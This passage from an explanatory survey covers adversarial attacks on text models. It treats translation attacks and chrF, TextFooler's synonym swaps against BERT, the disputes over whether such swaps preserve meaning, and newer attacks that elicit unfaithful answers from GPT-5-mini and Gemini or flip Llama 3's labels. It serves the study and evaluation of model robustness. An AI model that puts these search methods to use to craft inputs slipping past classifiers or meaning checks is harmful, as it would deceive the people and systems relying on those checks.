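| Character swap only | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |

chrF did best in every row, though its lead over METEOR in English was too small to be statistically reliable. But its agreement with people was weakest for character swaps, the only attack that passed the test. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that chrF may favour typos over word replacements. When they measured source similarity with METEOR instead, the nearest-neighbour attack preserved more than the character swaps in Czech and German, though not in French. They also report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 0.78. That does not mean that a pair above 0.78 has kept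 its meaning.

The chrF scores for some short examples show how little the metric depends on meaning. The second original sentence comes from *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which reproduces it with its errors.

| Original | Altered | Meaning | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| he's very friendly | he's very amicable | Kept | 0.43 |
| he's very friendly | he's very adversarial | Reversed | 0.44 |
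| John Biden just win the election | John Bdien just win the election | Kept | 0.82 |
| John Biden just win the election | John Biden just lost the election | Reversed | 0.76 |
| John Biden just win the election | John Bdien just win the elcetion | Kept | 0.65 |

An antonym scores slightly higher than a synonym because it shares more letters with "friendly". Reversing the result of the election lowers the score less than two harmless typos do, and in a longer sentence a single reversed word would lower it even less. The measure can also fail on the output side. In one of Michel and colleagues' examples, two typos in a French sentence led the system to drop "July" from "This was in July 1969", but d_tgt was 0, perhaps because the garbled output began with the same two words as the reference.

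More recent measures use trained language models and detect errors more reliably. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) inserted single errors into English translations and checked whether the scores from 14 measures fell. The chrF score fell for 88.8% of the errors, the best result among measures that only compare strings, while most of the trained measures reached about 95% or more. However, the size of the drop did not always match the seriousness of the error. The score from BERTScore, a trained measure, fell several times further when a sentence lost its capital letters than when it contained a wrong number. *ACES* (2022) found that trained measures may still give a seriously wrong translation the higher score if it shares many words with the reference.

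chrF is still useful for ordinary translations. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found it among the best measures for scoring individual passages, ahead of several trained ones, and called the result surprising. But a measure that ranks ordinary translations well can still be a poor guard against an attack program that searches for whatever the measure fails to detect.

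### Training on the altered sentences

A training experiment supports the two-sided definition without relying on chrF to compare the sources. Michel and colleagues trained the word-based LSTM on altered sentences paired with the original reference translations. If an alteration changes a sentence's meaning, the model learns from an incorrect translation.

Training only on source sentences altered by the unconstrained attack lowered the model's chrF on clean French text from 55.7 to 53.4 (out of 100), while training only on character swaps left it almost unchanged at 55.6. Training on character swaps also reduced the share of the output score lost to further swaps from 23.6% to 15.7%. Training on unconstrained alterations gave no such protection. Weighting original and altered sentences equally removed most of the harm to clean translation, and the model trained on character swaps kept most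 of its resistance. This protection is narrow because the test used the same kind of attack as the training.

### When the old reference no longer fits

Zhang and colleagues object that even a small replacement can change the correct translation, which makes the original reference the wrong standard. In one of their Chinese examples, a supposed synonym turned "high and new technologies" into "high-level leadership". The system translated the altered sentence as written, but its BLEU score against the original reference fell from 39.20 to 2.86. A strict enough check that the source sentence kept its meaning would exclude this case.

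The election sentence shows the opposite mistake. In October 2020, Google Translate translated both "win" and "lost" into the same Chinese phrase, meaning "has just won". This is an obstinate error because the translation should have changed but did not. Under Michel and colleagues' definition, d_tgt is 0, so S stays below 1 and the sentence does not count as an adversarial example.

Zhang and colleagues propose to translate each sentence into the other language and back, and to compare the result with the sentence that went in. If g is a system that translates in the reverse direction, the effect of the attack is

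E = sim(x, g(f(x))) − sim(x', g(f(x'))).

This compares the altered sentence with its own reconstruction and needs no new reference. In the election example, "lost" should come back as "won", which reveals the error. But g can make mistakes too. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives a case in which an attack changed "huge" to "light" in a Chinese sentence. The forward translation was good, and the back-translation introduced the error.

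Lai and colleagues add a second round trip that starts from the translation f(x'). If this text changes little when translated back and forth, the backward model g is probably working, and the forward model f probably caused the damage in the first round trip. They also drop the requirement that the altered source keep its original meaning. Both teams measure similarity with BLEU, though, so a reconstruction that differs from its source in one decisive word may still score well.

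### Newer systems and free-form answers

The character swaps of 2019 would probably do less harm now. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) added random typos to sentences and measured translation quality with COMET, a trained metric. For French to English, they estimated that swapping two letters in every word would lower the COMET score of a small conventional model by 66 points and that of GPT-3.5 by about 6, although the two scored almost equally on clean text. An attack would instead target the words where typos do the most harm. Deliberate attacks still worked on commercial services in 2025. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) tested Baidu, Ali and Google Translate and reports relative chrF losses of up to 0.62 and source similarity of up to 0.881.

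Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, apply a two-sided test to language models that answer questions from a supplied document. The reworded question and the original must entail each other, and the answer must stop being faithful to the document. A second language model gives a yes-or-no judgment on each condition. A large effect on the answer therefore can't make up for a change in the question, as it can with S.

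Their most effective attack on commercial models adapts *SECA* (2025), which searches for coherent rewordings that keep a question's meaning but make a model choose a wrong answer in multiple-choice tests. The table shows how often the adapted attack made three models answer unfaithfully when they had answered the original question faithfully.

| Documents | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-chat | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
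|---|---|---|---|
| General topics | 24.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Finance | 25.0% | 16.3% | 16.0% |
| Deliberately false | 70.3% | 56.8% | 46.7% |

In the last row, a model that ignores the document and states the truth counts as unfaithful. The test also counts some refusals as failures, and in about 23% of the successful attacks of this kind, the model declined to answer, hedged or said it lacked information. Sharma and colleagues chose smaller models that do not reason at length and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

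Two people checked 150 of the automatic judge's verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the judge was 0.80 and 0.86 on whether an answer was faithful, but only 0.68 and 0.64 on whether a question had kept its meaning. Some of the recorded successes may therefore involve questions whose meaning had changed.

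## Synonym swaps against BERT and what they did to meaning

Before researchers could ask a language model whether a sentence had kept its meaning, they relied on simpler filters. A dispute over these filters arose from TextFooler, an attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019). TextFooler replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. It made BERT misclassify most of the texts that the model had previously got right, and Jin and colleagues reported that the altered texts still meant much the same. Other researchers examined the swaps more closely and disagreed that the meaning had survived.

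### How TextFooler works

Jin and colleagues call an altered text valid if

f(x') ≠ f(x) and sim(x, x') ≥ ε.

The second condition is a similarity threshold. The attacker can send texts to the classifier and see its answer and its confidence in each label, but knows nothing about its inner workings.

The program first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Suppose a model is 98% confident that "A brilliant film from start to finish" is positive, but only 60% confident when "brilliant" is missing. The importance of "brilliant" is then 0.38. If a deletion changes the model's answer, the program adds the rise in confidence for the new label to the word's importance score. It skips function words such as "the" and "when".

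Starting with the most important word, the program finds the 50 nearest words in a "counter-fitted" embedding space, which places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. It discards words that are a different part of speech or whose cosine similarity to the original is too low. Jin and colleagues give the minimum similarity as 0.7, though later studies that ran the attack give 0.5. The program then puts each remaining candidate into the text, compares the new version with the old one using sentence embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), and discards candidates that fall below a similarity threshold.

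Finally, the program submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any version changes the predicted label, the program keeps the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the swap that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

TextFooler changed a classifier's prediction on one film review by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The table shows TextFooler's effect on BERT.

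| Dataset | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Sentiment of single sentences from film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB | Sentiment of whole film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp | Sentiment of customer reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| AG News | Topic of news items | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| SNLI | Natural language inference | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

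Ranking the words made the attack much more effective. When the program chose words at random instead, BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when it ranked them. Removing the sentence-similarity threshold had a much smaller effect, lowering the accuracy after the attack from 11.5% to 6.2%.

### The survey behind the claim

Jin and colleagues wanted altered texts to keep their label and meaning and to read fluently. To check this, they took 100 altered sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI, and had two native English speakers carry out each rating task. The judges gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of the MR sentences and 85% of the SNLI ones. Grammar ratings fell only slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5 on MR and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI.

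To assess meaning, the judges rated each pair "similar" (1), "ambiguous" (0.5) or "dissimilar" (0). The average scores were 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. The MR sentences came from an attack on an LSTM, so the judges saw no film reviews that had fooled BERT.

Jin and colleagues described some of the attack's mistakes. It changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is a synonym for a different sense of "show". They also warned about swaps that change the correct label. If the premise says that a kid is running, changing the hypothesis from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" means that it no longer follows, so a model that switches from "entailment" to "neutral" is right.

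### A different question for the judges

Morris and colleagues argued that the field lacked a common definition of a successful attack. They proposed one with two parts. The altered text must achieve the attacker's goal, such as a wrong label, and it must satisfy a set of constraints, each of which is either met or not. They sorted the constraints into four kinds and illustrated them with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

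- Semantics: "a winter's day" changes the meaning.
- Grammaticality: "Shall I compares thee" introduces an error.
- Overlap: heavy misspelling, such as "5umm3r's" for "summer's", changes too many characters.
- Non-suspicion: "Am I gonna compare thee" would look tampered with, since Shakespeare never used "gonna".

An attacker does not have to meet all four constraints. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs correct grammar, but someone illegally sharing a PDF can let it look altered because its readers won't mind. Label preservation is not one of the four because Morris and colleagues treat a constraint on meaning as a way to keep the correct label the same.

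They then tested TextFooler and the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues against these constraints. They suspected that asking people how "similar" two texts are inflates the scores, because two long passages that differ in a few words look similar even if those words reverse the meaning. They therefore highlighted the differences and asked whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each combination of attack and dataset, they collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful attacks, and they required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the earlier attack 2.70.

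TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In a separate test with movie-review (MR) sentences, people distinguished computer-altered texts from unaltered ones with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

These ratings are consistent with the earlier finding that most labels still fit after the swaps. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attack attempts. In one, "some clever bits" became "some clever smithereens" in a review that called the film "only partly satisfying". The phrase no longer makes sense, but the review is still negative, so BERT's switch to "positive" was an error. In another, praise for "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT's new label, "negative", is easy to defend. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* later asked 378 readers to label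 the texts.

### Stricter thresholds and lower success

Morris and colleagues next looked for similarity thresholds that matched human judgement. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum similarity between words at 0.9. They then generated altered texts at five thresholds for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and found that people agreed on average that the texts at 0.98 had kept their meaning.

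Morris and colleagues added both thresholds and a grammar checker to TextFooler to make a stricter version. Its average ratings for meaning were 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR, and people now picked out altered MR sentences only 58.8% of the time. But the attack rarely succeeded. The table shows its success rates against BERT with both thresholds and with one removed. MultiNLI is a second natural language inference dataset with more varied texts than SNLI.

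| Dataset | Original TextFooler | Strict version | Strict, no sentence threshold | Strict, no word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 44.4% | 82.7% |

Most of the fall in the attack's success rate came from the similarity threshold on individual words. Without that threshold, the attack succeeded slightly more often on IMDB than the original TextFooler did, even though every altered text still had to reach a sentence similarity of 0.98.

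The same approach showed that TextFooler had seemed better than the attack by Alzantot and colleagues because it had looser rules about which swaps were allowed. Jin and colleagues had reported success rates on SNLI of 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the older attack, but the two attacks differed in both their rules and their search methods. Morris and colleagues tested both search methods on MR under the same rules. Under TextFooler's loose rules, its own search succeeded 91.1% of the time and the older one 95.0%. Under strict rules, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. The older search was slightly better in both cases, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

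Jin and colleagues had found that adding TextFooler's examples to the training data made BERT somewhat harder to attack. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five training runs for each set of examples and found no significant change. They suggest that the earlier result may have come from a single lucky run.

### How many attacks keep the meaning?

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge 100 word swaps from each of four attacks. People saw one swap at a time, in a short fragment of its text with the changed word highlighted, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. A swap passed if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree". In a trial with word pairs, many people agreed that "good" could replace "bad", so the researchers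 added a note explaining that a word can fit a sentence without preserving its meaning.

| Attack | Source of replacement words | Average rating | Swaps that passed | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | WordNet, a database of word senses and synonyms | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly less |
| BERT-Attack | Words that BERT predicts for the position | 2.55 | 7% | Under 2% |
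| BAE | Words that BERT predicts for the position | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

BAE did worst even though it required a sentence similarity of 0.936, the highest threshold of the four. BERT suggests words that fit the context, and antonyms or unrelated words often fit as well as synonyms do.

The last column is an estimate, because an attack usually changes several words and the judges saw only one change at a time. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid if every one of its swaps passes. If q is the share of swaps that pass and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, then

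P(valid) ≈ p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so two swaps both pass 0.24 × 0.24 = 5.8% of the time, and three all pass 1.4% of the time. Suppose that 10% of attacks change one word, 10% change two, 20% change three and 60% change five. Then about 3.3% of attacks pass, and nearly three-quarters of those change a single word. Single-word attacks are uncommon. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on training texts, only 26% of the successful attacks on Yelp and 11% on AG News changed one or two words.

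From these estimates they conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid. The formula assumes that the swaps in a text pass or fail independently, which they admit is untrue, but they argue that it still overstates the share of valid attacks. Three of the four attacks choose the final swap for its high similarity, so the earlier swaps must be worse than average. For example, if a text has two swaps and one passes 44% of the time and the other 4%, the average is still 24%, but both pass only 1.8% of the time. People may also be less willing to accept several changes together than each one separately.

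The first argument works in the other direction for attacks with a single swap. That swap is also the final one, so it is probably better than average, and these attacks account for most of the valid cases. Swaps within one text may also often pass together because some sentences are easier to reword. In the extreme case, where the swaps in each text either all pass or all fail, about 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. The exact 96% figure is therefore uncertain, but most attacks fail the test even under this generous assumption.

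Requiring every swap to pass is also strict. It suits a test of meaning, but "clever smithereens" would fail even though the review's correct label stayed the same. The estimate therefore does not show that 96% of BERT's changed answers were correct.

### Where to set the threshold

Hauser and colleagues agree with Morris and colleagues that the original rules were too loose, but object to the new thresholds. Morris and colleagues set these at the similarity where people, on average, agree that the meaning is preserved. Many individual swaps below that point still preserve the meaning, but the strict attack can't use them. In Hauser and colleagues' survey, the chance that a swap passed rose steadily with both word and sentence similarity, so any cut-off will reject some good swaps and admit some bad ones.

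They also found a flaw in how TextFooler applies its sentence threshold. After each swap, the program compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so each step can stay within the limit while the text as a whole drifts far from the original. The next table shows TextFooler's success against BERT under different rules. In the last three rows, the program always compares the altered text with the original.

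| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, against the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, against the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The sentence threshold made almost no difference in its original form. Correcting the comparison without changing the thresholds cut the success rate by more than two-thirds on AG News and by almost half on Yelp.

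### Synonyms in the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause of the bad swaps. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which groups them by sense, but it puts the synonyms of every sense into one list. In the review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" expresses a good opinion, and "commend" is a synonym. In "The travel agent recommends not to travel", it means to push for something, and the synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". PWWS may therefore turn the review into "I highly urge it".

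Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 texts that fooled a version of BERT trained on AG News after PWWS had swapped some of their words. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text, and 75.4% were synonyms of it in a different sense. Another 3.8% were different forms of the same word. In one news item, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood was now said to have analysed "his lineage".

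The other sources of replacements contained even fewer synonyms. Of 30 candidates from a counter-fitted embedding space, on average only 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. BERT's predictions contained fewer synonyms still and occasionally included antonyms.

These counts depend on WordNet, which is an imperfect guide to meaning. Fewer than 1% of the candidates from the embedding space were synonyms in the right sense, yet people accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps in the earlier survey. The attack's filters may explain part of the gap, but WordNet probably also omits some acceptable replacements. The counts can also include bad swaps. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that a synonym in the right sense may not fit its surroundings, and people accepted only 13% of the swaps by PWWS.

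Similarity thresholds do not reliably remove bad candidates. Chiang and Lee tested whether word similarity could distinguish synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms, but only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against different forms of the same word it scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing, because "market" and "marketed" have closer embeddings than most real synonyms. Raising the threshold therefore favours changes of word form. The strict attack by Morris and colleagues produced phrases such as "turmoil in world oil marketed".

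Sentence similarity was even less useful. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a news item with random common words, the USE similarity around the last swap stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Chiang and Lee found the same weakness in other sentence encoders and explained that developers rarely train encoders to distinguish sentences that share most of their words.

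### When the similarity model makes the mistake

Some altered texts pass the similarity check because the similarity model wrongly rates them as close to the original. Morris calls these second-order adversarial examples. In a first-order example, the similarity check is correct and the classifier is wrong.

His example starts with the premise "Two bearded men sit side by side" and the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down". A program changed the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down". The classifier switched from "entailment" to "contradiction", which is correct. But USE gave the two hypotheses a similarity of 0.93, so an ordinary attack would have counted the switch as a classifier error.

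To compare similarity models, Morris ran the earlier antonym swaps and a synonym-swap attack meant to fool a classifier, each at many different thresholds. A good similarity model lets the synonym attack succeed often at thresholds that still block antonym swaps. He scored the models on this from 0 to 1 across nine classifiers. USE scored between 0.38 and 0.73 and did better than BERTScore on every classifier. BERTScore scored between 0.29 and 0.59, and he called it "nearly ineffectual" as a constraint.

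At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris infers that most published adversarial examples may be first-order. This inference is weak because his synonyms came from WordNet, and Chiang and Lee later found that most swaps by another WordNet attack used the wrong sense of the word. His attack rejected words to which a language model assigned low probability in context, which may have removed some wrong-sense swaps. Even so, some of the successes he counted as first-order were probably second-order. He also cites the earlier surveys as showing that altered texts preserve meaning about 65% of the time, but those surveys reported average ratings of 3.28 and 2.70 out of 5, not the share of texts that kept their meaning.

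### Was BERT robust, or were the attacks poor?

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than its reported failures suggest. They point out that the attacks rely on unfamiliar words. On AG News, the typical word TextFooler removed occurred 736 times in the training data, compared with 18 times for the typical replacement. When they trained BERT on texts with random swaps from the same embedding space, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp.

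Hauser and colleagues then added a second defence, which makes eight randomly reworded copies of each input and combines the model's answers. This reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% on both datasets, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary texts. However, the attack program had searched for weaknesses in the model alone, and they leave open how well the defence would work against attacks on the whole system.

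Morris and colleagues call models "relatively robust" to current synonym attacks when those attacks must preserve meaning and grammar, but they do not extend this claim to attacks that rephrase whole sentences. Chiang and Lee consider that genuine synonym attacks may not exist, but also that better methods may find them.

A successful attack that destroys a text's meaning doesn't show whether BERT can handle real synonyms. Even under the strict rules, though, the attack changed BERT's answer for 13.9% of the IMDB reviews it had classified correctly. In one MR sentence, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" was enough. The familiarity argument also has limits, because people do use rare words and a reliable classifier should be able to handle them. Still, success rates of 85% to 95% clearly reflected loose filters more than BERT's weaknesses.

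### What attacks check in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks often keep the old constraints. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) attacked two open chat models, Llama 3 and Mistral, by prompting them to rate their confidence in their answers and keeping the word swaps that lowered the rating. The replacements still come from counter-fitted embeddings, with at most five swaps per text. The attack also uses TextFooler's threshold for sentence similarity, which the paper gives as an angular similarity of 0.84, or a cosine similarity of about 0.88. It succeeded 17.9% to 45.7% of the time, depending on the model and task. In one example, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama 3's answer changed from "positive" to "negative".

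*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also uses counter-fitted neighbours. It limits the share of words it may change and picks the candidate with the highest sentence similarity, rather than requiring a fixed minimum. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* swaps words one at a time and stops if the similarity falls below a threshold. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) replaces USE with a newer sentence encoder whose scores correlate at about 0.87 with human judgements. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, calls most of its changes semantically faithful because their BERTScore was above 0.98, although Morris had found this measure nearly useless as a constraint.

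A text can score high on an automatic measure of similarity even when people judge that its meaning has changed. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that can replace or delete words. Among the versions that fool the classifier, it picks the one closest to the original according to BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning. The attack fooled a hardened fact-checking version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, almost every time, with an average similarity score of 0.84 out of 1. But when people checked a sample drawn almost entirely from these attacks, they found that only 7% of the texts had kept their meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% made no sense. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model used to propose replacements often produced antonyms,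 and that deleting words caused much of the nonsense.

Some researchers now use a language model to judge whether the altered text keeps the original's meaning. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) has a model score the similarity of the two texts from 1 to 10 and rejects altered texts that score below a threshold. A higher threshold keeps the altered text closer to the original but makes the attack succeed less often, the same trade-off that Morris and colleagues measured. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) combines a similarity threshold with two yes-or-no checks, on whether the core assertion is unchanged and whether the text is coherent. The first check should catch a reversed claim that scores highly because most of its words are the same.

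Language models used to judge meaning may share the weaknesses of the older measures. In the evaluation of *perturber*, the model's judgements of meaning largely agreed with the cosine similarity of embeddings across different kinds of rewording. Both measures may track meaning well, or both may make the same mistakes, and only human judgements of the same texts could show which.

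## Asking readers for the label: surveys and filtered benchmarks

Researchers can check whether an alteration has changed the correct label by showing people the altered text on its own and asking them to label it. The readers' answer serves as O(x'), so researchers don't have to choose a similarity threshold.

### A survey of nine attacks

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy listed 15 papers that had introduced attacks on text, and found that 11 had tested the results on six people or fewer, or on nobody. They therefore surveyed 378 adults about nine word-swapping attacks. They ran the attacks on classifiers of film and customer reviews and obtained 25,283 texts that fooled the model. The survey used 3,168 of these, all at most 50 words long, balanced to include both lightly altered texts and texts with up to 40% of their words changed.

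The questionnaire had three parts. In the first, each participant saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time in random order, and never two versions of the same text. Participants labelled each text as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. In the second part, they saw four more altered texts, were told how many words had changed, and tried to pick them out. In the third part, they saw those four texts beside the originals and rated from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes") whether the meaning had stayed the same.

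| Attack | Answers that matched the dataset's label | Answers of "computer-altered" | Average rating for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered texts) | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
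| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

FGA is a faster version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. IGA and PSO also improve a text over many rounds. CLARE, like BAE, takes its replacement words from a language model.

Readers gave the dataset's label to 71.86% of the altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put the other 28.14% in a different class from the original. But readers also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for a drop of only about 17 percentage points. For four of the attacks (IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler and FGA), the difference from unaltered text was not statistically significant. For BAE and CLARE, readers matched the dataset's label only slightly more than half the time.

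An attack can do well on one test and badly on another. BAE aroused less suspicion than any other attack except FGA, but it tied for last at preserving labels. A language model often proposes antonyms, which read naturally but reverse the label.

Changing more words made texts more suspicious, less clear and further from the original in meaning, but it did not reduce agreement about the label. A likely reason is that the sentiment of a short review often depends on one or two words, so an attack can reverse it with a single swap or preserve it while changing a dozen other words. The readers' command of English also made almost no difference to the labels. Native speakers matched the dataset's label 70.7% of the time and people with limited English 72.4%.

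### Reversed verdicts and unreadable texts

Participants had to answer "positive" or "negative", so the 17-point drop could have two causes. Let a be the rate at which readers match the dataset on unaltered texts, about 0.888. If the attacks reversed the correct label of a share s of the texts and left the rest as clear as before, the rate for altered texts would be

(1 − s)a + s(1 − a).

Setting this equal to 0.719 gives s ≈ 0.22. If the attacks instead garbled a share u of the texts so badly that readers could only guess, the rate would be

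(1 − u)a + u/2,

and u would be about 0.44. The same survey result therefore fits an attack that reverses about a fifth of the labels and one that makes over two-fifths of the texts unreadable. If the verdict is reversed, the model's new answer is correct. If the text is unreadable, it has no correct answer.

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) had already run a smaller survey that separates these cases by letting readers answer "cannot tell". They argue that a good adversarial example must read naturally and keep its label, as well as fool the model and resemble the original. Otherwise a program could succeed by replacing "amazing" with "awful", or one year with another in a passage about a date.

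Xu and colleagues measured the other three criteria automatically, but maintained that only people can decide whether a text still has its original label. They had reason to be cautious about automatic judgements, because a version of BERT trained to recognise acceptable sentences rated word salad as highly acceptable. They therefore measured fluency another way.

They compared attacks at equal strength by adjusting each one until it lowered the classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level. The table shows how readers judged short Yelp reviews when accuracy was about 70%. Readers saw 50 texts from each attack and 50 unaltered ones. HotFlip uses the model's gradients to choose which words to replace, and TYC shifts word embeddings and then finds the nearest real words.

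| Texts | Same sentiment as the original | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% |

TextFooler's harmful changes mostly led readers to give the opposite label, while TYC's did this about as often as they made texts unreadable. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks in a way "cheat". They warn that such texts may be useless for training, because they don't expose a real weakness in the classifier. They also say that attacks become stronger by preserving the label less often, but their figures support this less well. HotFlip's texts kept their sentiment in 44% of answers at a weaker setting and 57% at the stronger one, and with only 50 texts per setting, the rise may be due to chance.

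TextFooler did worse here than in the later survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. If the people who could not tell had been forced to guess, about 74% of answers would have matched the original label, compared with 85.9% in the later survey. The texts may explain the gap. Xu and colleagues point out that restaurant reviews use blunt words such as "awesome" and "awful", so a program can hardly change the classifier's answer without replacing them. The readers do not seem to explain it, since the same adjustment for guessing gives about 90% for unaltered texts, close to the later survey's 88.8%.

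### Why TextFooler scores 85.9% on one test and 4% on another

Hauser and colleagues had estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve meaning. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 85.9% of answers that matched the dataset's label, because the first figure measures whether meaning is preserved and the second measures agreement with the label.

The 85.9% is a share of individual readers' answers about whole texts, while the 4% is an estimated share of whole attacks, based on judgements of single swaps. One bad swap disqualifies the whole attack.

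The scales differ too. Guessing between two labels scores 50% on average, and even unaltered texts scored only 88.8%, so TextFooler's result is close to the best that any attack could achieve. On the meaning test, an attack can score as low as 0%. The texts were also different. Hauser and colleagues used news items and customer reviews, while Dyrmishi and colleagues used only short reviews and deliberately included many heavily altered ones. Subtracting one figure from the other would therefore be meaningless.

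Even so, much of the gap comes from the question people answered, because a similar gap appears within the later survey. Its participants gave TextFooler's texts the original label 85.9% of the time, but rated their preservation of meaning at 2.47 on average, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost". Both studies also rank the four attacks they share in the same order, with TextFooler first, followed by PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. The order is the same for labels, ratings of meaning and the share of swaps that passed.

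The choice of test thus matters most in judging whether the best of these attacks is any good. Most of the answers that TextFooler changed were mistakes according to the label, which is the right test if the claim is only that the classifier made mistakes. The 4% is more relevant to the claim that the classifier failed on a faithful rewording, and it shows that this claim is mostly false. The contrast is especially sharp for sentiment because readers can still choose between "positive" and "negative" when the wording is badly damaged.

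### Fact-checking: a ranking turned upside down

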